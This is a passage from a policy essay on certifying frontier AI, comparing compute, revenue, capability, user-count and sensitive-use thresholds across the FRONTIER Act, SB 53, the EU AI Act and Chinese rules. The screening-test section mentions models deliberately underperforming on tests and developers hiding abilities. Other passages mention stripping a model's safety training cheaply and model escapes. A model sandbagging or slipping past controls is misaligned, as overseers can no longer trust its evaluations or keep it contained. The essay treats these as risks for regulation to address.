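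For "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only the parameters used. If Pinecroft's model used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters per token, its training compute would be 3.6 × 10^24 operations, below both thresholds. An outsider who knew only the total number of parameters would overestimate the compute by a factor of ten.

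Outsiders often cannot calculate how much compute was used to train a model. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, counted 70 notable base models from 2023 but had compute figures for only 44. A regulator would do better if it could demand the developer's training records and compare them with those of the cloud company that supplied the chips.

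Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology recommends updates to the definition, and its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists the criteria, including simplicity and whether developers can tell before they start training or deploying a model that the law will cover them. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adds a third, whether outsiders can verify the answer. A definition based on compute does very well on the first two, and reasonably well on the third if the outsider is a regulator with legal powers.

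A developer that wants to avoid the rule can simply stop training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations. It might also hope to split the work into stages and count only the first, but the FRONTIER Act closes off that option by adding later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score.)

Counting the original training compute toward a fine-tuned model's total can cover too many models. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Yet if a three-person startup fine-tunes an openly released model that someone else trained with more than 10^26 operations, the bill's wording could make the startup a frontier developer. Excluding fine-tuned models would also be risky, since a little fine-tuning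 can remove safeguards. A certification law would do better to exempt harmless modifications explicitly.

### Counting money

Revenue and spending mainly measure a company's ability to pay for compliance. Auditors and tax authorities already check most of these figures, and a company usually knows months ahead that it will cross a threshold. These thresholds are also easy for politicians to bargain over. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53's revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million as its supporters tried to placate opponents, who also got rid of the attorney general's power to adjust the definition.

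A developer could get around a size test by putting its model in a small separate company, so the FRONTIER Act adds up the figures of a developer and its affiliates. But the House of Representatives text defines affiliates only by control "through an intermediary", so a lawyer could argue that a directly owned subsidiary isn't an affiliate. This looks like a drafting error. A harder case is a company with several large investors, none of which controls it.

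Anthropic's test depends on "AI-derived" revenue, which creates a different loophole. If a search company puts a chatbot above its results, its accountants would have a good deal of freedom to decide how much of its advertising income comes from AI. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by counting all revenue, but that includes revenue unrelated to AI, such as a supermarket chain's grocery sales.

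Three companies illustrate the differences. Pinecroft is an established firm with the 400-billion-parameter model. Tidewell is a two-year-old laboratory with rich investors and almost no customers. Ashgrove sells a strong model to a modest number of businesses. All three offer their models in Europe, and the finances of Pinecroft and Ashgrove have not changed for three years.

| | Pinecroft | Tidewell | Ashgrove |
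|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Revenue, all from AI | $2 billion a year | $5 million a year | $100 million a year |
| AI research spending | $4 billion a year | $1.5 billion a year | $600 million a year |
| FRONTIER Act | Not covered | Lowest tier only | Large developer |
| Anthropic's proposal | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| EU AI Act | Presumed systemic risk | Presumed systemic risk | Presumed systemic risk |

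Pinecroft has earned $6 billion and spent $12 billion over 36 months, which would make it a very large developer if it had a frontier model. The House bill places no requirements on Pinecroft because its model is below the compute threshold, but it requires a yearly audit of Ashgrove, which has a twentieth of Pinecroft's revenue.

Tidewell is the most worrying case. It has the most heavily trained model of the three, but the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers require both high revenue and high spending, so a laboratory with no customers stays in the lowest tier however much it spends. Tidewell would have to publish a report when it released the model, but would not need an outside audit. Anthropic's proposal would cover Tidewell because it requires only high revenue or high spending. It would not cover Ashgrove, however, because its financial thresholds are higher than the House bill's. The bill's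 large tier begins at about $17 million in revenue and $333 million in spending a year, averaged over three years.

If Congress attached a certification requirement to the very large tier, where the FRONTIER Act already requires a licensed assessor, none of these three models would need a certificate. The EU's rule covers all three because it has no financial threshold. That seems the better choice for a rule about mass-casualty risks, and legislators worried about small companies could subsidise their assessments.

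### Why compute thresholds go out of date

Each year developers need less compute to reach the same capability, because algorithms and data improve. Nobody knows the rate well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that estimates an improvement of roughly 2 to 6 times a year. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year. The high end is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach a given score.

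Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is about 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. He acknowledges that the evidence is poor. Researchers often fit a trend to only a handful of models, and some of these trends imply absurd rates, such as 30,000 times a year.

The assumed rate of algorithmic progress makes a large practical difference. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations to reach today. If the compute required falls by a factor of 3 each year, 10^25 operations would be enough in a little over two years. At a factor of 10, that would take one year, and at a factor of 60, less than seven months. Congress has trouble amending a statute in any of those periods.

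The problem may be less severe for small developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the measured gains from 2017 to 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run: a new model architecture and a better balance between model size and data. If so, companies with little compute gain less from new methods than the averages imply. The experiments were far smaller than frontier training runs, though. Ho points out that they used at most 10^18 operations, while the conclusions extend to 10^23. The experiments also leave out improvements in data, which he thinks account for much of the progress.

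The formula above covers pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies now follow it with long periods of reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that can make a smaller model better than a larger one. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A rule based on compute would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 above GPT-5, whether it counted only pre-training or all training. Developers publish little about post-training, so outsiders can't easily add it to the formula.

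The count of training operations leaves out **computation at the time of use**. A model can produce better answers if it reasons for longer, or makes many attempts and picks the best. Ansari gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 training operations if the model answers straight away, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can use much more computation on each answer. The cost of using models is also falling. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate for open-weight models, which anyone can download. It estimates that better algorithms alone divide the price of reaching a given score on graduate-level science questions by about 3.2 each year (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8).

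*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests using a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and the compute used in operation. With equal weights, a model trained with a hundredth of the compute would get the same total if it used a hundred times as much in operation. This measures capability better than training compute alone, but it would be difficult to base a law on. Training compute is fixed when the developer finishes training, whereas users can use ten times more compute next year. The certifier would have to assume some level of use, and actual use might turn out to be very different.

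**Distillation** means training a small model (the student) on the outputs of a large one (the teacher). Ho's example is DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. If Larkfield distilled Heron equally well, training the copy would take 9 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU's threshold as well as the American ones. I would not expect a frontier model to lose so little when compressed this much, since DistilBERT is a small model from a much simpler period. But a copy that lost a quarter of Heron's general ability might still retain its information about pathogens. A law could count the teacher's compute towards the student's total, though this would be hard to apply when a company has trained on a competitor's outputs without admitting it.

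### A threshold that can only go up

This suggests that a compute threshold should fall over time. Barnett argues that governments have to lower the threshold once developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the official in charge must review the thresholds at least every two years and consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, but she can only "increase" them. If she found that training a dangerous model now took 3 × 10^25 operations, she would have to ask Congress for a new law to lower the threshold.

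The drafters were probably also concerned that a fixed threshold catches more and more models as developers use more compute, including many that are no longer near the frontier. Compute use for the largest models grows about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Epoch AI projected in May 2025 that about 30 notable models would have exceeded 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 (plausible range 10 to 80), and more than 200 by 2030. This count treats all the versions a developer makes from one base model as a single model, so the workload could be several times greater if every version needs its own certificate.

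A fixed compute threshold can end up covering hundreds of ordinary models while missing efficient, dangerous ones, and changing the number can't fix both errors. The EU's approach is more flexible because exceeding its threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations only creates a presumption that a model presents systemic risks. A developer can argue that its model does not, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that has equivalent capabilities. A certification law that uses compute needs at least that much discretion to exempt models above its threshold and include models below it.

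### A year behind the best

Brundage and colleagues avoid absolute numbers. Their one-year definition resembles that of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, and lets assessors use either general benchmarks or tests of dangerous capabilities.

Applying a one-year cutoff requires converting it into a score. One candidate measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra led it with 166 in September 2026. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in 2024, so a model would have needed roughly 152 to count as frontier that month. The threshold for September 2027 would be 166, the best score from a year earlier, regardless of what developers release in between. Developers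 would therefore know the threshold a year ahead, even if they did not know whether their next model would exceed it.

Anyone with access to the finished model can check its score before release, but the result depends on the choice of benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored higher than Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index but lower on software engineering. A developer near the threshold would lobby for a mix of tests that gave its model a slightly lower score.

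The definition would cover the best openly released models. According to Epoch AI, they have trailed closed models on the index by an average of four months since January 2026. On hacking abilities, the lag is six to seven months in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* data and four to seven months in a British government analysis reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). A regulator might not be able to enforce the rule against their developers.

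A relative definition adjusts automatically as algorithms improve, but it can give odd results when the pace of progress changes. If progress stopped for a year, no new model would outperform the best existing ones, so the Forum's definition would leave no frontier models to certify. If progress were rapid, the definition would cover models with very different abilities.

A more basic objection is that a model does not become less dangerous because a competitor releases a better one. Suppose Ashgrove trains a model in late 2027 that scores 165. It would not count as frontier, even though it would have been nearly the best in the world a year earlier. If a model at that level could help someone make a biological weapon in 2026, it could still do so in 2027.

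For catastrophic risks, a one-year rule needs an absolute test beside it. Without one, no certifier would look at Ashgrove's model. Stopping Ashgrove would prevent little harm if people could already get the same dangerous help from similar models on the market, and testers would know more about models of that generation. But if certification has worked, those earlier models have good safeguards, and Ashgrove could be the first company to release the capability without an effective filter.

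### Testing whether a model needs testing

An absolute capability test would check whether a model can do certain dangerous things, regardless of its size, developer or competitors. It would include the distilled copy of Heron and exclude a huge model that was good only at translating novels. It could also cover specialised models. Brundage and colleagues note that a system trained on unusual data might be dangerous in one area despite scoring poorly on general benchmarks, and they suggest separate thresholds for particular risks. The classified hacking benchmark in the June executive order already works somewhat like this.

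Under a capability threshold, someone has to test a model to find out whether the law requires it to be tested. Developers can reasonably complain that they would not know whether they needed a certificate until they had finished an expensive training run, a problem California's criteria are meant to avoid. Anthropic's proposal mentions a capability threshold only as a possible later addition, for when dangerous models take less compute to train.

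I don't think this circularity makes screening unworkable, because the screening test can be much smaller than the certification test. It could be short and mostly automated, with fixed questions on biology and hacking and a fixed computing budget for each answer. It would only decide which models go on to the certifier, who might spend weeks trying to break their safeguards. Doctors similarly use cheap blood tests to decide who needs a biopsy.

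Cheating is a more serious problem, because companies would want low scores on this test to avoid certification. A developer could give its model poor instructions, withhold its tools or train it to fail the relevant questions. A capable model might also perform badly on purpose. The developer therefore should not be the only one to run the test. A certifier could repeat it on a sample of models, with access to versions without safeguards and permission to fine-tune them, which would make abilities harder to hide. The certifier would also need to keep some questions secret.

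Compute is still useful for deciding who takes the screening test. Ansari concludes that training thresholds work as a pre-screen but can't be a complete system of regulation, which seems right. The pre-screen threshold can be far below 10^26 operations because a developer who isn't exempted at this stage loses an afternoon or two, not months. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably exceeded 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. There are surely more now, but an automated test could handle many hundreds.

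If the law set this first threshold at 10^24 operations, Pinecroft, Tidewell and Ashgrove would know before training that they had to take the screening test. Larkfield would also know this for a distilled Heron that took 9 × 10^24 operations. At Ho's rate of a tenfold drop each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take less than 10^24 in about two years. The regulator would therefore need the power to lower the threshold, and to require testing of a smaller model when there was evidence that it was dangerous.

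## Defining large populations and sensitive contexts

A screening test can show that Heron is capable enough to be dangerous, but not how many people will use it or what they will rely on it for. Suppose each of Larkfield's 20 million subscribers asks Heron ten questions a day, and one answer in a million leads someone to take a dangerous dose of a medicine. That would happen to 200 people a day. If the same model had only 2,000 users, it would happen about once every 50 days.

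A doctor who is wrong about a drug harms only her own patients, but Heron would repeat the mistake to everyone who asked the same question. A single update could introduce such a mistake overnight.

How much harm a mistake does depends on the setting. If Heron recommends a dull film, someone wastes an evening. But suppose Larkfield's hospital group has 40 hospitals, and Heron sorts 100 emergency patients a day in each. If it underrates the urgency of one patient in a thousand, four people a day wait too long for a doctor.

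This arithmetic supports stricter rules for popular systems and medical ones, but it doesn't address biological weapons, where one user can be enough to cause the harm. Someone who wants Heron's help with a pathogen needs one account and, on average, fifty attempts to get past the filter. If a rule applied only above a million users, Larkfield could sell Heron to 900,000 people without having to comply.

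Someone who stole a model could use it without an account. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's openly released Llama 2 models for under $200 of computing. The paper concludes that test results for the original model don't carry over to altered copies, which people can use before anyone has tested them. The FRONTIER Act and SB 53 mainly address catastrophic risks, so it makes sense that they set their thresholds by compute and money rather than by number of users.

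Reach and context should therefore be extra reasons to require a certificate, not conditions that a dangerous model must also meet. The document version of the Safe AI for Humanity Foundation's proposal makes them conditions, so a frontier model with 900,000 users and no sensitive use would not need a certificate. Toh and Jain avoid this mistake. They rate a system on capability, autonomy, field of use, and declared purpose and safety record, then assign it the highest tier that any of these indicates, so a company can't lower a powerful model's tier by describing it as a teaching aid.

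### How existing laws measure reach

Lawmakers have chosen very different numbers, partly because they were worried about different things.

| Law | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million people a month in the EU, about a tenth of its population | Risk assessments, outside audits, access to data for researchers |
| EU AI Act, criteria for designating a model | 10,000 registered business users in the EU | A presumption that the model has a high impact on the market |
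| China's 2018 rules for online services | No number; the capacity to influence public opinion or mobilise people | A security assessment, repeated after marked growth |
| China's 2026 rules for AI companions | 1 million registered users or 100,000 active each month | A new safety assessment |

The Digital Services Act regulates online platforms and search engines, and its strictest duties apply to those with more than 45 million users. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission placed ChatGPT in this group, making it the first AI chatbot included, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026). The Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine because it can search the web. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that 159.1 million people in the EU use that function. It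 also notes that ordinary chat often involves no search, and that nobody yet knows whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately.

Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* reports that OpenAI announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 120 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission took another ten months to designate it, and the company then had four months to comply, so the duties begin in January 2027. If a certification rule worked at that speed, more than a quarter of the EU's population would be using a system before its developer had to do anything.

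The AI Act's figure of 10,000 business users is a rough measure of how far a model has spread into other companies' products, where it may reach millions of people. The figure does not trigger any duties by itself. The list of criteria on artificialintelligenceact.eu also includes the number of registered end-users, benchmark results and the model's autonomy. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* page, the Commission can designate a model for its impact as well as its capabilities, so a model below the compute threshold can be designated partly because of its reach.

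China's older test concerns the kind of influence a service has. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) shows that the rules cover forums, chat rooms, short videos and anything else that can incite the public to "engage in specific activities". A small chat service can therefore qualify, even though a very popular calculator does not. This makes sense if the aim is to control political speech, but a company can't tell from its own records whether the rules apply to it.

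The Chinese authorities added numerical thresholds for AI companions. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that providers must assess these services before launch and again when they reach either of two user thresholds. One of these, 100,000 people, is less than 0.01% of China's population. A low threshold is reasonable because the authorities were worried about emotional dependence and the exploitation of vulnerable users, which can seriously harm each person affected. A single threshold for every kind of AI system would be too high for companions or too low for translation apps.

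### What to count

Larkfield could honestly count the people Heron reaches in several ways. Heron has 20 million paying subscribers, some of whom share an account with their families. A bank and a travel company have also built Heron into apps with 60 million users between them, but these count as two customers in Larkfield's sales records. The hospitals might have 20,000 staff who use Heron to sort nearly 1.5 million patients a year.

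Under the Digital Services Act, a company should count each person only once where possible, even if they use both its website and its app. Prighter's *Recital 77* adds that the count excludes incidental use through other providers. DSA Observatory's *Average monthly active recipients in the DSA* notes that someone who opens a page and leaves immediately can be counted, even without an account.

Counting people makes more sense than counting accounts, but an AI law should also count people who use a model through other companies' products. The bank's customers receive Heron's answers and are exposed to its mistakes. The bank could tell Larkfield how many monthly users it has, and Larkfield could add them to its own. The total would count some people twice, since Larkfield can't tell which of its subscribers also bank there. The double counting matters only near the threshold, and Larkfield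 could commission a survey if it thought the total was unfair.

The law should also count people who are affected by a system but don't use it. If it counts only users, the hospital system has a reach of 20,000 people, even though a patient placed in the wrong queue has more to lose than the nurse using the system.

Companies may try to stay below a user threshold by dividing a product into parts. PYMNTS reports that the European Commission based its WhatsApp decision on the 51.7 million users of the app's one regulated feature, Channels, which is used for broadcasting. If a certification law also counted each feature separately, Larkfield could offer Heron Search, Heron Health and Heron Tutor and keep each one below the threshold. The law should combine the users of everything that runs on the same model.

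Even a perfect count of people would understate the reach of agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. One subscriber can leave a hundred copies of Heron working overnight, sending emails and changing files. The number of tasks is a better measure for agents, but it would be a poor one for a phone keyboard that queries a model every time the user pauses.

### When a system grows past the threshold

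Nobody knows at launch how many people will use a system. ChatGPT had more than 100 million users within months of its release in 2022. A threshold based on the number of users is therefore hard to apply when certifying a system before release, because the system may cross it afterwards.

China's 2018 rules give a service 30 working days to submit a new assessment after marked growth, and the EU gives a newly designated service four months to comply. People can keep using the service meanwhile. A stricter rule would make Larkfield stop accepting new users at the threshold until it had a certificate. That would keep more people from using an uncertified system, but existing users would still have one.

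It would be better to make companies apply early. If Larkfield's forecasts for its investors showed that it expected to pass a million users in the first year, it would need the certificate before launch. Other companies would have to apply when they reached half the threshold, and stop adding users at the threshold if they still had no certificate. They would also have to count their users every month. The European Commission asks for new figures at least every six months, but a service that doubled every month would grow 64-fold in that time.

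The rule for leaving the group matters less, but it should prevent companies from moving in and out as their user numbers change with the seasons. The Commission ends a designation only after a service has stayed below 45 million users for a full year.

### Which uses are sensitive

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses is the most detailed legal definition of a sensitive context. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* names particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. These uses include marking students' work, monitoring exams for cheating, pricing life insurance and helping a judge research the law. The list does not include a hospital's room-booking system.

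Small differences in what a system does can determine whether it is high-risk. The AI Act Service Desk's official examples include a public authority using AI to invite people to breast cancer screening. The system is high-risk if it evaluates whether each person is eligible, but generally not if it only identifies people who need preventive care. Credit scoring is also listed as high-risk, with an exception for detecting fraud. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), a law firm's commentary, says that the Commission reads this exception narrowly and would not extend it to checks for money laundering.

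A system with a listed use can still escape the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 6* page gives four grounds for this:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper review.
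- It prepares material for an assessment.

The provider decides for itself whether one of these applies, though it has to document its reasoning and register the system.

Larkfield would probably fail if it argued that Heron only prepares a decision for the nurse, who checks every patient. According to DLA Piper, the Commission's draft guidelines normally treat tools that score or rank job candidates as high-risk if people rely on the results, and ranking patients is similar. The Act also denies all four exceptions to systems that profile people, and EU law counts the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's health as profiling. This outcome is sensible because a nurse with forty people waiting will mostly follow the ranking.

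Medical device law offers another approach. It covers software as well as equipment, depending on what the manufacturer intends the product to do. In the United States, a 2016 statute exempts some software that advises clinicians, if they can independently review the basis for its advice and need not rely mainly on that advice. It would be hard to tell whether Heron met that condition, because a language model's explanation may not reflect how it arrived at its advice.

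The main advantage of a list is that a company can look up its product, and the main weakness is that lawmakers write it before they know all the uses. The EU's list, for example, has no entry for AI companions, which China now regulates closely. A legislator could instead use a general test of how severe the possible harm is and whether anyone could reverse it. Such a test would give more weight to the irreversible harm of treating a stroke too late than to a wrongly refused loan, which the bank can reconsider. Qiao and colleagues propose a similar approach, with tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, and prompt response and containment where harms are frequent and spread quickly.

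Companies would apply a general test to themselves, and most would find their own products harmless. A regulator could instead designate particular systems, as the Commission did with ChatGPT, but that would be slow if it had to consider thousands of them.

These approaches work better together. The law could start with a list, let the regulator add uses to it, and make severity and reversibility the grounds for adding one. The EU already does much of this. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses without a new act of parliament. A certification law would also need an emergency power to add uses because a new use of AI can spread widely in much less than a year.

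### Developers who do not choose the use

Lists and device laws both rely on a product having a particular intended purpose, but Larkfield designed Heron to answer almost anything. If a subscriber describes her chest pain and asks whether to call an ambulance, Heron is in effect triaging her, even though it wasn't sold to her as a medical product.

Under the Commission's draft guidelines, the intended purpose of a general-purpose system depends on how its provider presents it. If Larkfield's advertising, contracts and instructions present Heron as useful for everything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertisements showed a manager using Heron to choose between job applicants. DLA Piper says this creates a presumption against broadly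 marketed systems and may set "a high bar". The draft is not binding, and EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines* gives the end of 2026 as the target for a final version.

The draft rightly stops companies from using their contracts to disown a use they advertise. But Larkfield could add the same exclusions to every document while its subscribers kept asking about chest pain. A certification law should therefore cover actual use as well. Larkfield could sample conversations, with privacy protections, and report how many concerned medical emergencies or other listed uses. If a great many did, the certifier would test how well Heron handled them, regardless of how Larkfield advertised it.

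### Certifying the model, the system or both

A certifier that examined only the model could test Heron on pathogens once, and everyone who built a product on it could rely on the result. But the certifier would know nothing about the hospital's patients, its software or how busy its nurses were. Examining only finished systems would cover these details, but if a thousand companies built products on Heron, a thousand certifiers might repeat the same biology tests.

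Aviation regulators deal with a similar problem by certifying an engine separately from the aircraft that uses it. An AI law could do the same. Larkfield would get a certificate for Heron that covered catastrophic risks and stated the conditions it depended on, such as the use of a particular filter. Whoever turned Heron into a triage system would need a second certificate. The certifier would check that those conditions still held and then focus on risks to patients.

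Most products would need only the model's certificate. If the travel company used Heron to suggest hotels and left the filter in place, no one would need to examine its app. An openly released model is harder to certify, because the developer can't make anyone keep the filter. Its certifier would have to judge the model as if users had removed the safeguards.

### When a hospital adapts a model

European law already divides responsibility between the original provider and the organisation that changes a system. The current text, on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page, makes a hospital the legal provider of a high-risk system in any of these situations:

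- It puts its own name on an existing high-risk system, although a contract can allocate the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system.
- It changes the purpose of an ordinary system in a way that makes the system high-risk.

If the hospital bought a finished triage product from Larkfield and followed the instructions, Larkfield would remain the provider. If the hospital instead took the general version of Heron and wrote instructions for ranking patients, it would normally become the provider and have to get the system assessed. Larkfield would then have to supply technical documentation, describe known failures, and give the hospital access for testing.

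However, the Act excuses Larkfield from this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn Heron into a high-risk system. This exemption and the draft guidelines each give developers a reason to prohibit medical use. A hospital that went ahead anyway would be responsible for a system whose workings it had no right to examine. But if Larkfield had marketed Heron for every purpose, the draft guidelines would make Heron high-risk from the start. The hospital would then not have changed Heron's purpose and Larkfield might still be the provider, so the two could have a long dispute over which of them needed the certificate.

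The definition of a substantial modification is also unsettled. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reports that the EU's AI Office is still developing guidelines on it.

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes an EU threshold for the underlying model, which counts as new if modifying it takes more than one third of the original training compute. For Heron that would be 10^26 operations, far more than any hospital would use. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that the test is really whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Compute is a poor guide to that, given that researchers removed a model's safety training for under $200. A certification law should treat the removal of a safeguard as a major change, however little compute it takes.

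Qiao and colleagues would divide responsibility according to who controls the model, its interface, its permissions and its uses. Larkfield would therefore answer for Heron's knowledge of pathogens, for the filter, and for telling hospitals about known faults. The hospital would answer for the instructions it wrote, the patient records it connected and the training of its nurses. Few hospitals could prepare a certification application themselves, so most would buy from a medical software company that had already obtained the certificate. A hospital that used such a product as instructed would not need its own certificate.

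### Four systems

The table applies three possible triggers to four systems. Its threshold of a million users comes from the Safe AI for Humanity Foundation's proposal, which does not justify the number. The proposal also leaves "sensitive" undefined, so the table uses the EU's list.

| System | Frontier capability? | More than a million people? | Sensitive use? | What needs a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
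| Frontier chatbot with 500 million users | Yes | Yes | Yes, in effect, since some users will ask about emergencies | The model and the app |
| Frontier model sold to 40 hospitals for triage | Yes | Only if patients count | Yes | The model and the triage system |
| Frontier model used only inside its developer | Yes | No | Not usually | The model, before risky internal uses |
| Weak model with 100 million users | No | Yes | Depends on the product | Only versions for sensitive uses |

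A chatbot with 500 million users would need a certificate under almost any definition of a large population. The certifier would struggle to decide what to examine, because so many users will try nearly everything. If each user asks ten questions a day, an error that occurs once in a million answers would happen 5,000 times a day, yet could easily be too rare to show up in testing. The developer could release the certified app to 1% of its users first, which would at first expose 5 million people to the error instead of 500 million.

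The hospital model has few users, so a rule based on the number of accounts might miss it. The capability trigger would cover it because someone has to check that a hospital employee, or a thief with an employee's password, can't use it to design a pathogen, and the context trigger would cover it because someone has to check that it recognises a heart attack. These checks need different experts, which is another reason to certify the model and the triage system separately.

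A model used only inside the company has no public users to count. Its dangers come from theft, from actions it takes on the company's own systems, and from escapes like those that Anthropic disclosed. Toh and Jain's scale of autonomy suggests a better trigger for certification than reach. The scale runs from level 0, where a system only answers prompts, to level 4, where it can acquire resources, create other agents or change its own deployment. At level 3, a system works for long periods with authority to act outside the conversation. A law could require developers to get a certificate before letting a frontier model operate at level 3 or 4, even if only their own staff used it. The certifier would mainly examine the company's security and the model's permissions, rather than the filters on the public app.

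The weak model might rewrite text messages on a hundred million phones. It could offend people or garble an important message, and at that scale it would do so often. But the company would soon notice and could send out a correction, so monitoring and outside audits after launch suit it better than a certificate before launch. That changes if someone sells the same model to hospitals, because a weak model judges symptoms less accurately than Heron and may well be more dangerous in an emergency room. The document version of the foundation's proposal would still require only a model card. A context trigger should apply to weak models too, even if a law on frontier AI leaves them to medical device regulators.

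## Setting the standard a system must meet

A certifier that finds the one-in-fifty flaw in Heron's biological-weapons filter needs a standard for deciding whether to refuse the certificate. The law could set a minimum test score, require specific safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things, or cap the probability of a disaster. It could also require Larkfield to argue in writing that Heron is safe and have experts judge the argument.

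### Test scores

A certifier applies a fixed score by running a standard set of questions or attacks and counting the results, as China's regulators do. Larkfield can run a similar test beforehand, and two certifiers should get nearly the same result. If Heron's filter had to stop 999 of every 1,000 attacks in the set, Heron would fail without any need for argument.

Real attackers don't restrict themselves to the 1,000 attacks in the test set. If those attacks leak, a developer can train its filter to stop all of them and still miss the next one somebody invents. Nobody knows how many lives depend on the difference between stopping 99% of attacks and stopping 99.9%. Scores also go out of date, and the Foundation for American Innovation opposes writing them into a statute because today's criteria will become "at best quantitatively misguided and at worst non-applicable". That is a good reason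 to let a regulator change the scores, but it doesn't rule out using them.

### Capability limits and safeguards

In their own safety policies, most leading developers instead name dangerous abilities and promise extra safeguards for any model that has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found this approach in nine of the twelve policies that companies had published by December 2025. Under OpenAI's policy, a model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too.

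The companies agree that helping someone make a biological weapon should count, but they draw the line in different places:

| Company and level | Who gets help | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Significantly help them make or obtain, and then use, a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon |
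| OpenAI, High | Novices with basic relevant training | Give meaningful help with a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what tools from 2021 offered |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Attackers with low to medium resources | Add to the expected harm, on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI |
| Magic | Non-experts | Enable them to synthesise a viable pandemic agent |

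To apply one of these limits, a certifier needs evidence about people as well as models. It might give one group of science graduates Heron without its filter and another only a search engine, then compare their plans. The experiment is slow, and the certifier can't let anyone carry out the last steps of a plan.

If the certifier compared new models like Heron with those already on sale, each would seem to add very little danger, and the permitted level of danger could rise with every release. OpenAI avoids this by comparing its models with the tools of 2021. The FRONTIER Act has a similar protection. It excuses a model for giving out information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, but it doesn't count another foundation model as "elsewhere".

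A capability limit only determines which models need safeguards. The certifier also has to know how good the safeguards must be, and company policies are vague about this. OpenAI's policy, for example, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Larkfield could say that its filter meets this standard because it stops 49 of every 50 attempts.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models leaves even more to the company. Signatories define their own tiers of risk, under a measure quoted by METR. The tiers must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached, so that there is always a warning level ahead. Each signatory also writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, according to the list of commitments on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

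The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) limits this freedom somewhat. Signatories accept that they will often have to use at least the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. But if most companies' filters are leaky, a state-of-the-art filter may be leaky too. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the code's safety chapter may shape what the rest of the world expects of developers. A certification law could borrow the code's measurable tiers, but it couldn't let each applicant decide how much risk is acceptable.

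### Why aviation can use a number

The law could set the standard directly, as a numerical limit on risk. For instance, it might allow a model to add no more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an attack that kills more than 50 people.

Aircraft designers must already limit each type of failure that would destroy an airliner to about one in a billion flight hours. Regulators derived this figure from the accident record. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of those, or one per ten million hours. The regulators assumed that a design had about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, so they allowed each a hundredth of that rate.

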